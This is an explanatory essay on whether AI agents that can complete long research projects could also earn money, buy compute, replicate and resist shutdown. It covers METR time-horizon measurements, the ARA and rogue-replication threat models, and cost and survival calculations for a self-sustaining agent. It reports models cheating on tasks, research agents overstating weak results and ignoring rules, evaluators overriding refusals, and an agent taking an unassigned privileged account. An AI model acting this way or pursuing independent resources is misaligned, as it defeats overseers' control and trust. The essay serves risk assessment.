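# Whether an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning research project could also acquire resources on its own

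## What exactly is being asked?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can act on a computer over many steps. Evaluators often measure the length of the software or research tasks an agent can finish without help. Some risk assessments then use the result to judge a different ability, which is whether the agent could obtain money and computing power and keep running outside human control. This inference is appealing because a laboratory can set and score a long technical task, but cannot easily test whether a model would stay solvent and evade shutdown for a year.

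The question compares two cases. In the first, an agent receives a research question, a budget of GPUs (the processors on which machine-learning models run) and a project that would take a skilled researcher six months, or roughly a thousand working hours. The agent itself may need much less time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of this case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent got six days, $3,000 in credits for calling the model, further credits for GPUs, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference, and the people who had spent months on the original paper graded the agent's paper.

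In the other case, the agent has to find its own money, computers and accounts. A researcher at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, described one starting point in a 2023 post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*. The agent begins in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine, an internet connection, a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a little money. It must earn more than its upkeep costs, buy computing power with the surplus and set up working copies of itself. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), its revenue has to cover running the model, computing power, storage and transaction fees, with reserves for lean periods and failures. The paper predicts that such an agent would depend on cryptocurrency, because an agent is not a natural person and would have trouble with ordinary banks.

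The research project is a *bounded task*, meaning that someone else supplies the goal, the resources, the permissions and the end point. A bounded task can still be hard to do and hard to score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most recent tests of research agents score results automatically on a fixed, narrow metric. Such tests offer *checkable feedback*, a fast and easily obtained signal of whether an attempt worked, so an agent can improve by trying repeatedly. Nobody can score the choice of a hypothesis or the decision to abandon a dead end that way. A six-month project will usually include work with and without checkable feedback, and the proportions affect what success would show.

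The agent that covers its own costs has to engage in *resource acquisition*, which means obtaining money, computing power, accounts or access that nobody gave it. The term covers lawful freelance work as well as theft, and small acts as well as large ones. For instance, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent must submit a training job before a deadline. It can use its assigned account and file an official request for more GPU quota, or submit the job under a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. Using the privileged account is resource acquisition, even though it is hardly an attempt to become independent.

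### Where the terms come from

The larger ability got its name from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at ARC Evals, which has since become the non-profit METR, and they called the ability *autonomous replication and adaptation*, or ARA. On their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

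- earn money, whether by freelancing or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other assets into more computing power;
- install its weights and its scaffolding (the program that links the model to its tools) on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy has failed and switch to a different one.

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) involves acquiring resources, such as by earning money and buying computing power, as well as engineering work, such as installing a model on a new machine. Machine-learning research requires the same kind of engineering, so research ability is relevant to that part of ARA almost by definition. The dispute is about whether it is also relevant to the rest, including resource acquisition.

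A system can meet the definition without being able to copy its own weights out of the developer's computers. Kinniment and colleagues left this ability out on purpose, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. In that situation the model already has access to its weights, and whoever holds them can train it further to make it more capable. The researchers' underlying worry was that the effects become hard to predict once a system can spread copies of itself beyond human control, because an assessor then has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years.

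Their definition refers to new challenges met *in the wild*, meaning on real systems and markets, among people and institutions that may resist. Tests only approximate these conditions. In the pilot that accompanied the definition, four agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks. The evaluators supplied account credentials for most tasks, and they intercepted any email to a real person and played the recipient themselves.

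The 2023 post on ARA also required the system to either stay hidden from law enforcement or withstand fairly serious attempts to shut it down. The post then relaxed this requirement because no laboratory can test it directly. To meet the threshold, a system only has to go from one copy to a few and plausibly be able to resist opposition.

This resistance is central to what METR later called *rogue replication*. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes a threat model in which AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut those resources down. The evaluation lists the automation of AI research as a separate threat model, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off a rapid acceleration. METR uses the same measure to help assess both threats. This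 measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes half the time. The tasks used to calculate it come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Two related ideas are easy to confuse with rogue replication. A *rogue deployment*, in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such agents might run on an AI company's own machines, where they would have no bills to pay. *Self-replication*, in the narrow sense, means only copying. In the experiments of *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a system had to transfer its full parameters to a target machine and run there, which does not require it to earn anything. Papers sometimes treat copying and acquiring resources as a single capability.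 *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing agents for real-world harm, describes earlier work on whether agents can acquire resources and replicate, then says later work found "this capability" in 11 of 32 systems.

*Self-sufficient AI*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is a far more demanding idea. She means AI systems that, together with factories, mines and robots, could maintain themselves and keep growing even if every human died. An agent that sells its labour and rents its servers doesn't meet that standard, because it depends on the human economy for both its income and its hardware.

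### Ability and inclination

The usual explanation for why a model would acquire resources without being asked is that doing so is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach another goal. Money and computing power help with almost any aim. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents that choose their means rationally are by default likely to pursue goals that are useful for a wide range of final goals.

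*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes this instrumental power-seeking from an intrinsic preference for power. It tests for the intrinsic preference with multiple-choice questions that give the model no task, so the model cannot be choosing power as a means to complete one. It tests for the instrumental kind by giving the model the role of an agent and observing whether it seeks power as a step towards its task. The agent with the GPU deadline would need only a task to finish and an account it could use, not an intrinsic preference for power.

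A model's ability to acquire resources is a *capability*, and its tendency to do so unprompted is a *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already paired tests of dangerous capabilities with tests of whether a model is inclined to use them for harm.

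Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure capability alone by overriding refusals. When GPT-4 or Claude, the models behind their agents, refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to make a plan, then let it continue. In one staged phishing run, whose target had consented, the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. The result of such a run is some evidence of what the model could do, but not of what it would have done without intervention.

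Capability scores can understate what a model can do, because they depend on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and training used to bring out its best performance in a test. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results described only four particular agents, and that others might build more capable ones from the same models.

### Three questions in one

The claim that a model capable of a six-month research project "could also acquire resources on its own" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

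It can mean that research ability is *sufficient*, so that any agent able to complete the project can also acquire and keep resources in the wild. The 2023 post on ARA leans toward this view. It lists a machine-learning project among the tasks whose completion would be a sign that an agent has passed the threshold. The agent has to gather data and fine-tune another agent (train it further), achieving more than half the gain that ARC Evals could produce with a month's work. According to the post, success would point to a general competence likely to be enough for ARA, and the agent might then train away its remaining weaknesses. The post labels these tasks speculative and offers no experiment in support.

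The claim can also mean that research ability is *necessary*, in which case its absence is reassuring. METR relied on a version of this reasoning when it projected how far the time horizons of OpenAI's models might rise within six months and judged rogue replication very unlikely in that period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly compares GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes with the weeks-long horizon it assumes autonomous replication requires.

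The answer depends heavily on how much research ability is supposed to be necessary. The 2023 post lists tasks that almost any ARA-capable system should manage, and the technical ones are modest, such as installing a small language model on a rented server or repairing a broken software package. The author expected most models to be relatively strong at machine learning and coding, so failing these tasks would be informative evidence that a system is not ARA-capable, but also allowed that a system might hire humans to do the work. This supports the view that basic engineering skill is necessary, but not that a system must be able to complete a six-month research project.

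The question could refer to two different claims. One is that being able to complete the research project is sufficient for being able to acquire and keep resources, so any AI that can do the first can do the second. The other is that it is necessary, so an AI that can't complete the project can't acquire and keep resources either. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and wrongly accepting each has different consequences. An assessor who wrongly believes the research ability is sufficient raises a false alarm, while one who wrongly believes it is necessary may clear a model that can already support itself. Even if the research ability is necessary, testing for it stops being useful once models have it, because having it doesn't show whether they can acquire and keep resources.

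Few people would defend either implication without exceptions. The practical dispute is usually about *transfer*, meaning how far ability or training in one kind of task improves performance in another. Rising scores in both research and money-making are not enough to show transfer, because newer models tend to be better at many things at once, and both scores could rise for years without either skill contributing to the other.

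Finally, the claim that a model could acquire resources can be confused with the claim that it would. A model might be able to acquire resources but never do so unless someone told it to. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in which the model plays a system administrator, links loss of control to the combination of a capable model and a propensity to seek power. The capability still matters when the propensity is low, because a person can instruct a model to make money, or retrain a stolen copy until it stops refusing.

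### Four answers

People who take up the question tend to give one of four answers.

- Long-task ability is general. Planning, persistence and recovery from mistakes are as useful in a market as in a laboratory, so a model that can run a six-month project can probably also support itself.
- Long-task ability is specific to work with checkable feedback. METR found in 2026 that agents complete software projects worth days or weeks of an expert's time where progress is cheap to verify, and that they are significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries.
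- Acquiring resources is easier than research and arrives first. Routine paid work and routine fraud require no discovery, and a model could live on either long before it could produce a good paper.
- The ability may exist without the inclination. METR reported in the same document that it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This answer concerns propensity, so a person can hold it together with any of the others.

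## How close are models to a six-month research project?

According to press accounts of METR's latest measurements, published in November 2026, the strongest models complete about half of the technical tasks that would take a skilled human a working week. A six-month project is about 25 times as long. If recent trends continue, models would close that gap in one to two years. However, the trend comes mostly from tasks that a computer can score, and agents do much worse on the parts of research that need judgment.

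### How the time horizon works

METR's staff introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They began by timing people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, so that each task had a length in human working time. The tasks ran from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extends the method to other domains, such as self-driving. Next, an agent attempted every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, which gave a success rate for each task. The last step was to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

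P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, t and h matter only through their ratio. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task therefore lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount as going from eight hours to sixteen.

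METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two points fix β at about 0.69, and the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). On this curve, the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 20% of 64-hour tasks and 1.6% of 1,000-hour tasks.

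eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon "is not a measure of continuous runtime". An agent may run for a week and achieve nothing, while one with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in far less time.

The 50% horizon also doesn't measure reliability. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. In the example above, reaching 80% success on a 1,000-hour project would require a 50% horizon of 4,000 hours, two doublings beyond 1,000 hours.

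The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A project that takes a specialist six months might therefore count as several years on METR's scale.

### The latest readings

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. That November, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. The problem was worse with Mythos Preview, for which METR's *Task-Completion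 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem. When METR (2026) evaluated it in June, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means, broadly, getting a passing score in a way that the task was not supposed to allow. The horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts, and R&D World reports three results:

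- 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule;
- 71 hours if METR discards them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The upper end of that confidence interval is more than ten times the length of a six-month project, so the test could rule out very little.

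METR updated these measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new collection with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes this from another outlet, The Information, so the 40 hours used below is a rounded, second-hand figure.

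### Extrapolating to six months

A model's time horizon must double log₂(1,000/h) times to grow from h hours to the 1,000 working hours of a six-month project. That is about 6 doublings from 16 hours and about 4.6 from 40 hours. How long this takes depends on which trend continues.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 18 months | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | 22 months | 17 months |
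| 4 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| 7 months | 42 months | 32 months |

The 89-day rate is METR's January 2026 revised estimate for the period since 2024, and the seven-month rate is the original estimate for the period since 2019. The 3.6-month rate comes from the November update, and Newsroom America gives four months for the earlier chart. Counting from early 2026 for Mythos Preview and from the autumn for GPT-6 Astra, the three faster rates all give dates for a six-month project between late 2027 and the spring of 2028. OpenAI's target for an "automated AI researcher" is March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

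That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the dates rest on similar data. The forecast also depends on the starting point, which changes with how cheating is scored. Sol's lowest figure leaves 6.5 doublings to go, and its highest leaves fewer than two. At four months per doubling, the wait is 26 months from the lowest figure and under 8 from the highest, a difference of about a year and a half.

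The curve is also based on few long tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so a 1,000-hour project is more than a hundred times longer than most of them. The November collection includes longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. Timing people directly on six-month tasks would be very expensive, since even one attempt takes six months.

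The method also keeps changing. In January METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks, re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and put the doubling time over the whole series at 196 days. In March it corrected its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. These changes are small compared with the others, because a 20% cut delays the forecast by only about a third of a doubling time.

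The pace could also change. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports its rough estimate that the use of AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If AI's contribution to its own development grows, a straight line on the chart will underestimate future progress. But METR also warned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the improvement, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

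Two of the adjustments described earlier push the date back. Requiring 80% success adds about eight months at a four-month doubling time, and measuring the six months by a specialist's speed could add as many as thirteen more. The extrapolation is best read as a reason to take seriously the possibility that models will complete six-month projects within a few years, but it can't support a particular date.

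### Long tasks with a clear target

Some tests already use tasks that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's MirrorCode (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild an existing program from its behaviour alone. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to finish one such task, which was estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 80 to 680 working hours.

Even the low end of that estimate is well past the one-week horizon, and the high end is two-thirds of a six-month project. But a single success does not establish a 50% success rate, and the wide range shows how uncertain the human time is. The task also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can check the original whenever it is unsure what its program should do, and it never has to decide what to build or whether the result is worth having.

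Tasks of this kind are also convenient to train on. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether language models can rebuild programs from scratch, and *ProgramGym* (2026) provides training environments for agents that reproduce programs. Models may therefore improve faster at rebuilding programs than at long projects in general.

METR has also measured progress in money, using an "expenditure horizon," the budget at which an agent and a human get the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two of the contest's most active contributors and, separately, an AI model estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes around 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500.

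Six models then started from an already highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of human work, and six months of work would cost $150,000.

Volunteers had already found 78 improvements before the agents started, which makes this test harder than it may seem. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. The contributors said most of their own time had gone into ideas that failed. A six-month research project would involve a lot of this work, usually without a measure as clear as a timed run to show which ideas failed.

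### Work inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that its own staff assign. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These rates are far below what METR's curve implies. With a 40-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier example, a model should complete about 87% of six-hour tasks. The gap probably has several causes, including ambiguous or impossible assignments and tools that break. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards for such problems and still finds that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, he finds, the length is about nine minutes. He calculates that projections from benchmarks overstate these lengths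 by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. But the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks, though still low, nearly tripled in seven months. If OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is about three hours, a 1,000-hour project is a little over eight doublings away, or nearly three years at four months per doubling.

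The agents' success rates also vary a lot by type of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A long project needs all three, and weakness in one can hold up the others. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. In a six-month project without supervision, later experiments would build on those mistakes.

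### Open-ended research

METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but the safer reading is that models have improved and their best designs are now close to the standard. In another task, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

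The closest thing to a trial of the six-month project is the "shadow evaluation" by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed all of the engineering without human help and proposed directions that closely resembled those the original researchers had taken.

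Even so, both papers were clear rejections. The original researchers gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest mark was 3 out of 4, for the personas paper's originality. The graders found that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The agents' logs show that they tested promising hypotheses on small datasets, which they had put together by hand or generated artificially, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get reviews from other AI systems, and none of the dozens of rounds of self-review recommended acceptance. Those reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded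 mainly by adding caveats.

More time would probably not have helped the two agents much unless they had also used it differently. They had six days, while the original researchers had worked for months, but both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model credits unspent. They could see their spending and had instructions to use the remainder. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

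The evidence is limited to two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Peer review is also noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But that noise is unlikely to explain scores this low, and the graders rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures.

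Newer models might do better, and the improvement on METR's design task is a reason to expect that. But the obstacle for the models tested was deciding what was worth doing and when to start again. Models could learn to complete longer tasks with automatic scoring and still have this problem.

### What finishing would demonstrate, and what the project supplies

Suppose that a model did complete a six-month project, and that experts in the field accepted the result. That would be strong evidence of several abilities:

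- **Planning.** The agent would have turned a broad question into a series of experiments and kept them pointed at the question for months.
- **Recovery from error.** It would have noticed that an approach had failed and replaced it, which the agents in the shadow evaluations didn't do after the first ten hours.
- **Managing a budget.** It would have divided limited time and computing power between exploring ideas and testing the best ones. Leaving half the money unspent on a paper that keeps failing review is poor management, even if it looks thrifty.
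- **Judging its own work.** It would have known the difference between a result and a result good enough to publish.

The last of these matters less if the project consists mostly of work with checkable feedback, as a program rebuild does. In either case, the people who set the project would have supplied a good deal:

- **The question.** Somebody has already decided that the problem is worth six months and roughly what an answer looks like. An agent looking for income has to find out what anyone will pay for.
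- **The computing power.** The agent in the shadow evaluations had to spend its credits sensibly but never had to earn them, and an empty account would have ended the experiment rather than the agent's existence.
- **Legal identity.** The researchers or their employers hold the accounts and sign the contracts. No cloud company or bank asks the agent to prove who it is.
- **Tolerance of mistakes.** A failed experiment wastes some time and money, and the agent can run it again. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish errors. A flagged payment or a suspended account may be impossible to undo.
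- **A lack of opposition.** METR also acknowledged that none of its original tasks involved other autonomous agents, whether as partners or as competitors. A research question may be hard, but it doesn't change its defences after a failed attempt, and nobody is trying to switch the project off.

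## What would an AI need to obtain and keep resources on its own?

An agent without a sponsor has to find its own substitute for everything that a research project supplies, and then hold on to it. Published threat models divide the work in different ways, but between them they call for five things:

- **Income.** The agent earns, trades or steals enough to pay its bills, unless it takes resources directly and so has fewer bills.
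- **Computing power.** It rents, buys or takes over machines to run on.
- **Accounts and identity.** It deals with banks, cloud companies and marketplaces, which usually want to know who their customer is.
- **A model to run.** It holds a copy of a model's weights, or it pays a company for access to a model.
- **Continued operation.** It survives crashes, price changes, closed accounts and people who want to stop it.

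Self-replication in the narrow sense involves only a machine and a model. An agent that supports itself needs everything on the list, although it can sometimes substitute one item for another. It needs less income if it steals computing power. A human partner can provide a name and a bank account, but with that help the agent is hardly acting on its own.

If an agent can't repair what breaks, a failure in any one part can stop it. If each of the five parts independently has a 95% chance of lasting through any given month, there is a 77% chance that all five will last a month and a less than 5% chance that they will all last a year. So the agent will probably not survive a year, even if every part works well in separate tests.

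### Identity, and whose model it is

An agent's trouble with banks is part of a wider identity problem that it can't solve by cleverness alone, because the solution depends on what institutions accept. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that an agent can't sign a binding contract either, unless a legal entity sponsors it. A shell company or a trust doesn't remove the agent's dependence on others, since it still needs human directors or beneficiaries.

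Xu proposes getting around this with a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single institution controls. Anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can hold and send funds on it without asking permission. A *smart contract*, a program on the ledger, can hold a client's payment and release it once the work meets agreed conditions. Xu also proposes a market where GPU owners list their machines and agents bid for time on them with funds from their own wallets.

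This would help most with work that a program can check. A smart contract can verify that a calculation is correct, but not whether an illustration should satisfy a client. For other work the agent needs a reputation, and a new agent has none. Xu suggests a public score built from completed jobs, which an agent could even pledge as collateral. If copies of an agent shared one record, a scandal involving any of them would damage them all, but with separate records each new copy would have to build a reputation from scratch.

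An agent may also depend on the company that supplies its model. If it pays for access, it doesn't need to rent a large machine and pays only for what it uses, but the company can cut it off. An agent with its own copy of the weights avoids this risk but needs hardware that can run them. The leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models private, so an agent built on one of those models has to buy access unless the weights leak or the model copies them out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are weaker but can't be withdrawn.

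### Three levels of success

"Acquiring resources" can mean taking a resource once, covering one's own running costs, or growing. These differ so much in difficulty that evidence about one may be nearly useless for judging another.

An AI needs only one opportunity to take a resource once, for example by submitting its training job under a privileged account. That could take minutes, and the AI wouldn't need to find customers or survive an investigation. To cover its running costs, it would have to keep earning income for months while prices change and accounts close. To grow, it would also need a surplus large enough to set up new copies faster than old ones disappear.

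*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper from April 2026, gives the most detailed account of the two higher levels. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

- **operational independence**, meaning that it works without real-time human oversight;
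- **resource autonomy**, meaning that it can obtain and spend enough to keep going without a fixed sponsor;
- **persistence**, meaning that it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- **adaptive capability**, meaning that it can change its strategies and tools as conditions change.

The paper arranges these properties in ascending levels. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, and can stop the agent by revoking them. At Level 2, the agent's expected income covers its costs, but it still depends on a particular host or account. Closing that account stops the agent, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can set up working copies elsewhere, so others continue when one copy fails. At Level 4, the agent also rewrites its own methods, tests the changes and undoes the ones that make things worse.

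The ladder has no level for taking a resource once. An agent that breaks into one server while its developer pays for everything else is at Level 1, the same level as an agent that has never left its test environment. An assessor who used only the ladder could therefore miss a serious incident.

The paper assumes that developers set the agent's top-level goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the underlying model follows instructions. A person launches the agent and then leaves it to run on its own. A working example would therefore be evidence that an AI can obtain and keep resources, but not that it tends to do so without being told to.

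The developer may also keep a share of the money. Copies could hold independent wallets, draw on a wallet shared with the developer, or keep their own wallets and pay a sort of tax on any surplus. According to the paper, arrangements that pay the developer are likely to come first, because they give developers a reason to build the agent. A shared wallet is a weak point, though, since the developer can empty it.

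The argument for taking this possibility seriously soon is that the components already exist. Software can hold a cryptocurrency wallet, rent a server and update its own code, and agents have done some paid work. Combining these abilities is much harder, and the paper acknowledges that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods in realistic conditions. Small mistakes accumulate over a long job, and an agent that modifies itself can lose abilities. The paper argues that an agent only has to be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. That is reasonable for an agent that can store its files and wait, but less convincing for one that has to pay server rent every day.

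### What it costs to keep running

The condition for Level 2 is that expected revenue over some period is at least as large as operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. For an agent with its own weights, the largest is probably the hardware that runs the model. This is commonly a single machine with eight GPUs, which at an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU per hour costs 8 × 24 × $2.50 = $480 a day, or about $175,000 a year.

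Rental prices vary by chip, seller and month, and each extra dollar on the hourly price adds $192 a day. The number of agents sharing the machine matters more. A GPU can work on many conversations at once, because each pass through the model's weights can produce the next piece of text for all of them. Additional agents therefore add little to the bill until the machine reaches its memory or speed limits.

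| Rent per GPU per hour | Whole machine, per day | Per agent, 20 sharing | Per agent, 100 sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $288 | $14.40 | $2.88 |
| $2.50 | $480 | $24.00 | $4.80 |
| $4.00 | $768 | $38.40 | $7.68 |

If twenty agents share a machine that costs $20 an hour, each agent costs $1 an hour. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a similar figure from the developer MiniMax, which reported that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Sharing a machine can decide whether an agent earns enough to keep running, because it lowers the agent's cost from $480 a day to $24. For example, the paper mentions a blogging agent whose builder said it made about $200 in a week. That would cover one agent's share of the machine for the week, but less than half a day of the whole machine.

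Sharing a machine lowers the cost per agent, but together the agents must still find enough paid work to cover the full $480 rent. Twenty copies of one model will probably look for the same kinds of work. If the owner switches off the machine, they all stop.

The largest models need more than one machine. In a forum debate in 2024, one participant guessed that a leading model's weights might take up 5 terabytes even after compression, which would fill 8 to 12 eight-GPU machines. At $480 per machine per day, these would cost $3,840 to $5,760 a day. Another participant roughly calculated that an ordinary data-centre network would limit a still larger model, spread over 20 machines, to perhaps 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second.

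At $480 a day each, the 20 machines cost $9,600 a day. Their 15,000 tokens per second can support 300 agents at 50 tokens per second each, so each agent costs $32 a day. A very large model may therefore be affordable per agent but still too expensive for an agent that is just starting out, because it would have to pay nearly $10,000 for the first day and find enough paid work for 300 agents to justify the expense.

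Breaking even on average is also not enough to survive. Income from odd jobs is irregular, and an agent with no credit stops when its money runs out. If average income exactly equals cost, random swings will eventually exhaust any finite reserve. If there is an average surplus, a standard approximation gives the chance of ever running out:

P(ruin) ≈ e^(−2mx/s²)

Here m is the average daily surplus, x is the starting reserve and s is the standard deviation of the daily result, a measure of how much it varies. Suppose the agent pays $480 a day and earns $528 on average, and its daily result has a standard deviation of about $480. With a week's costs in reserve ($3,360), its chance of eventually going broke is about 25%. With 30 days' costs ($14,400), the chance falls to about 0.25%. A modest profit can therefore support an agent for a very long time if someone gives it a month's costs at the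 start or it has a lucky first few weeks.

### When a population grows

Growth depends on the rate λ at which each running instance funds a new one and the rate μ at which each instance disappears, whether through bankruptcy, breakdown or shutdown. An instance should be defined as a machine or group of machines, since all the agents on it disappear together. Starting from one instance, the average population after t days is e^((λ−μ)t), so it grows only if λ is greater than μ.

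*Self-Sovereign Agent* uses the same comparison as its test for Level 3, treating a line of copies as persistent once new copies appear faster than existing ones are taken down. This is too optimistic for a single founder, which may disappear before it has funded anything.

The probability that the whole line dies out, q, follows from considering what happens first. The founder disappears before funding a copy with probability μ/(λ+μ), and then the line is over. Otherwise there are two instances, each with its own line, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore:

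q = μ/(λ+μ) + (λ/(λ+μ))q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = μ/λ. If λ is greater than μ, the extinction probability is the smaller solution, μ/λ. Otherwise, extinction is certain.

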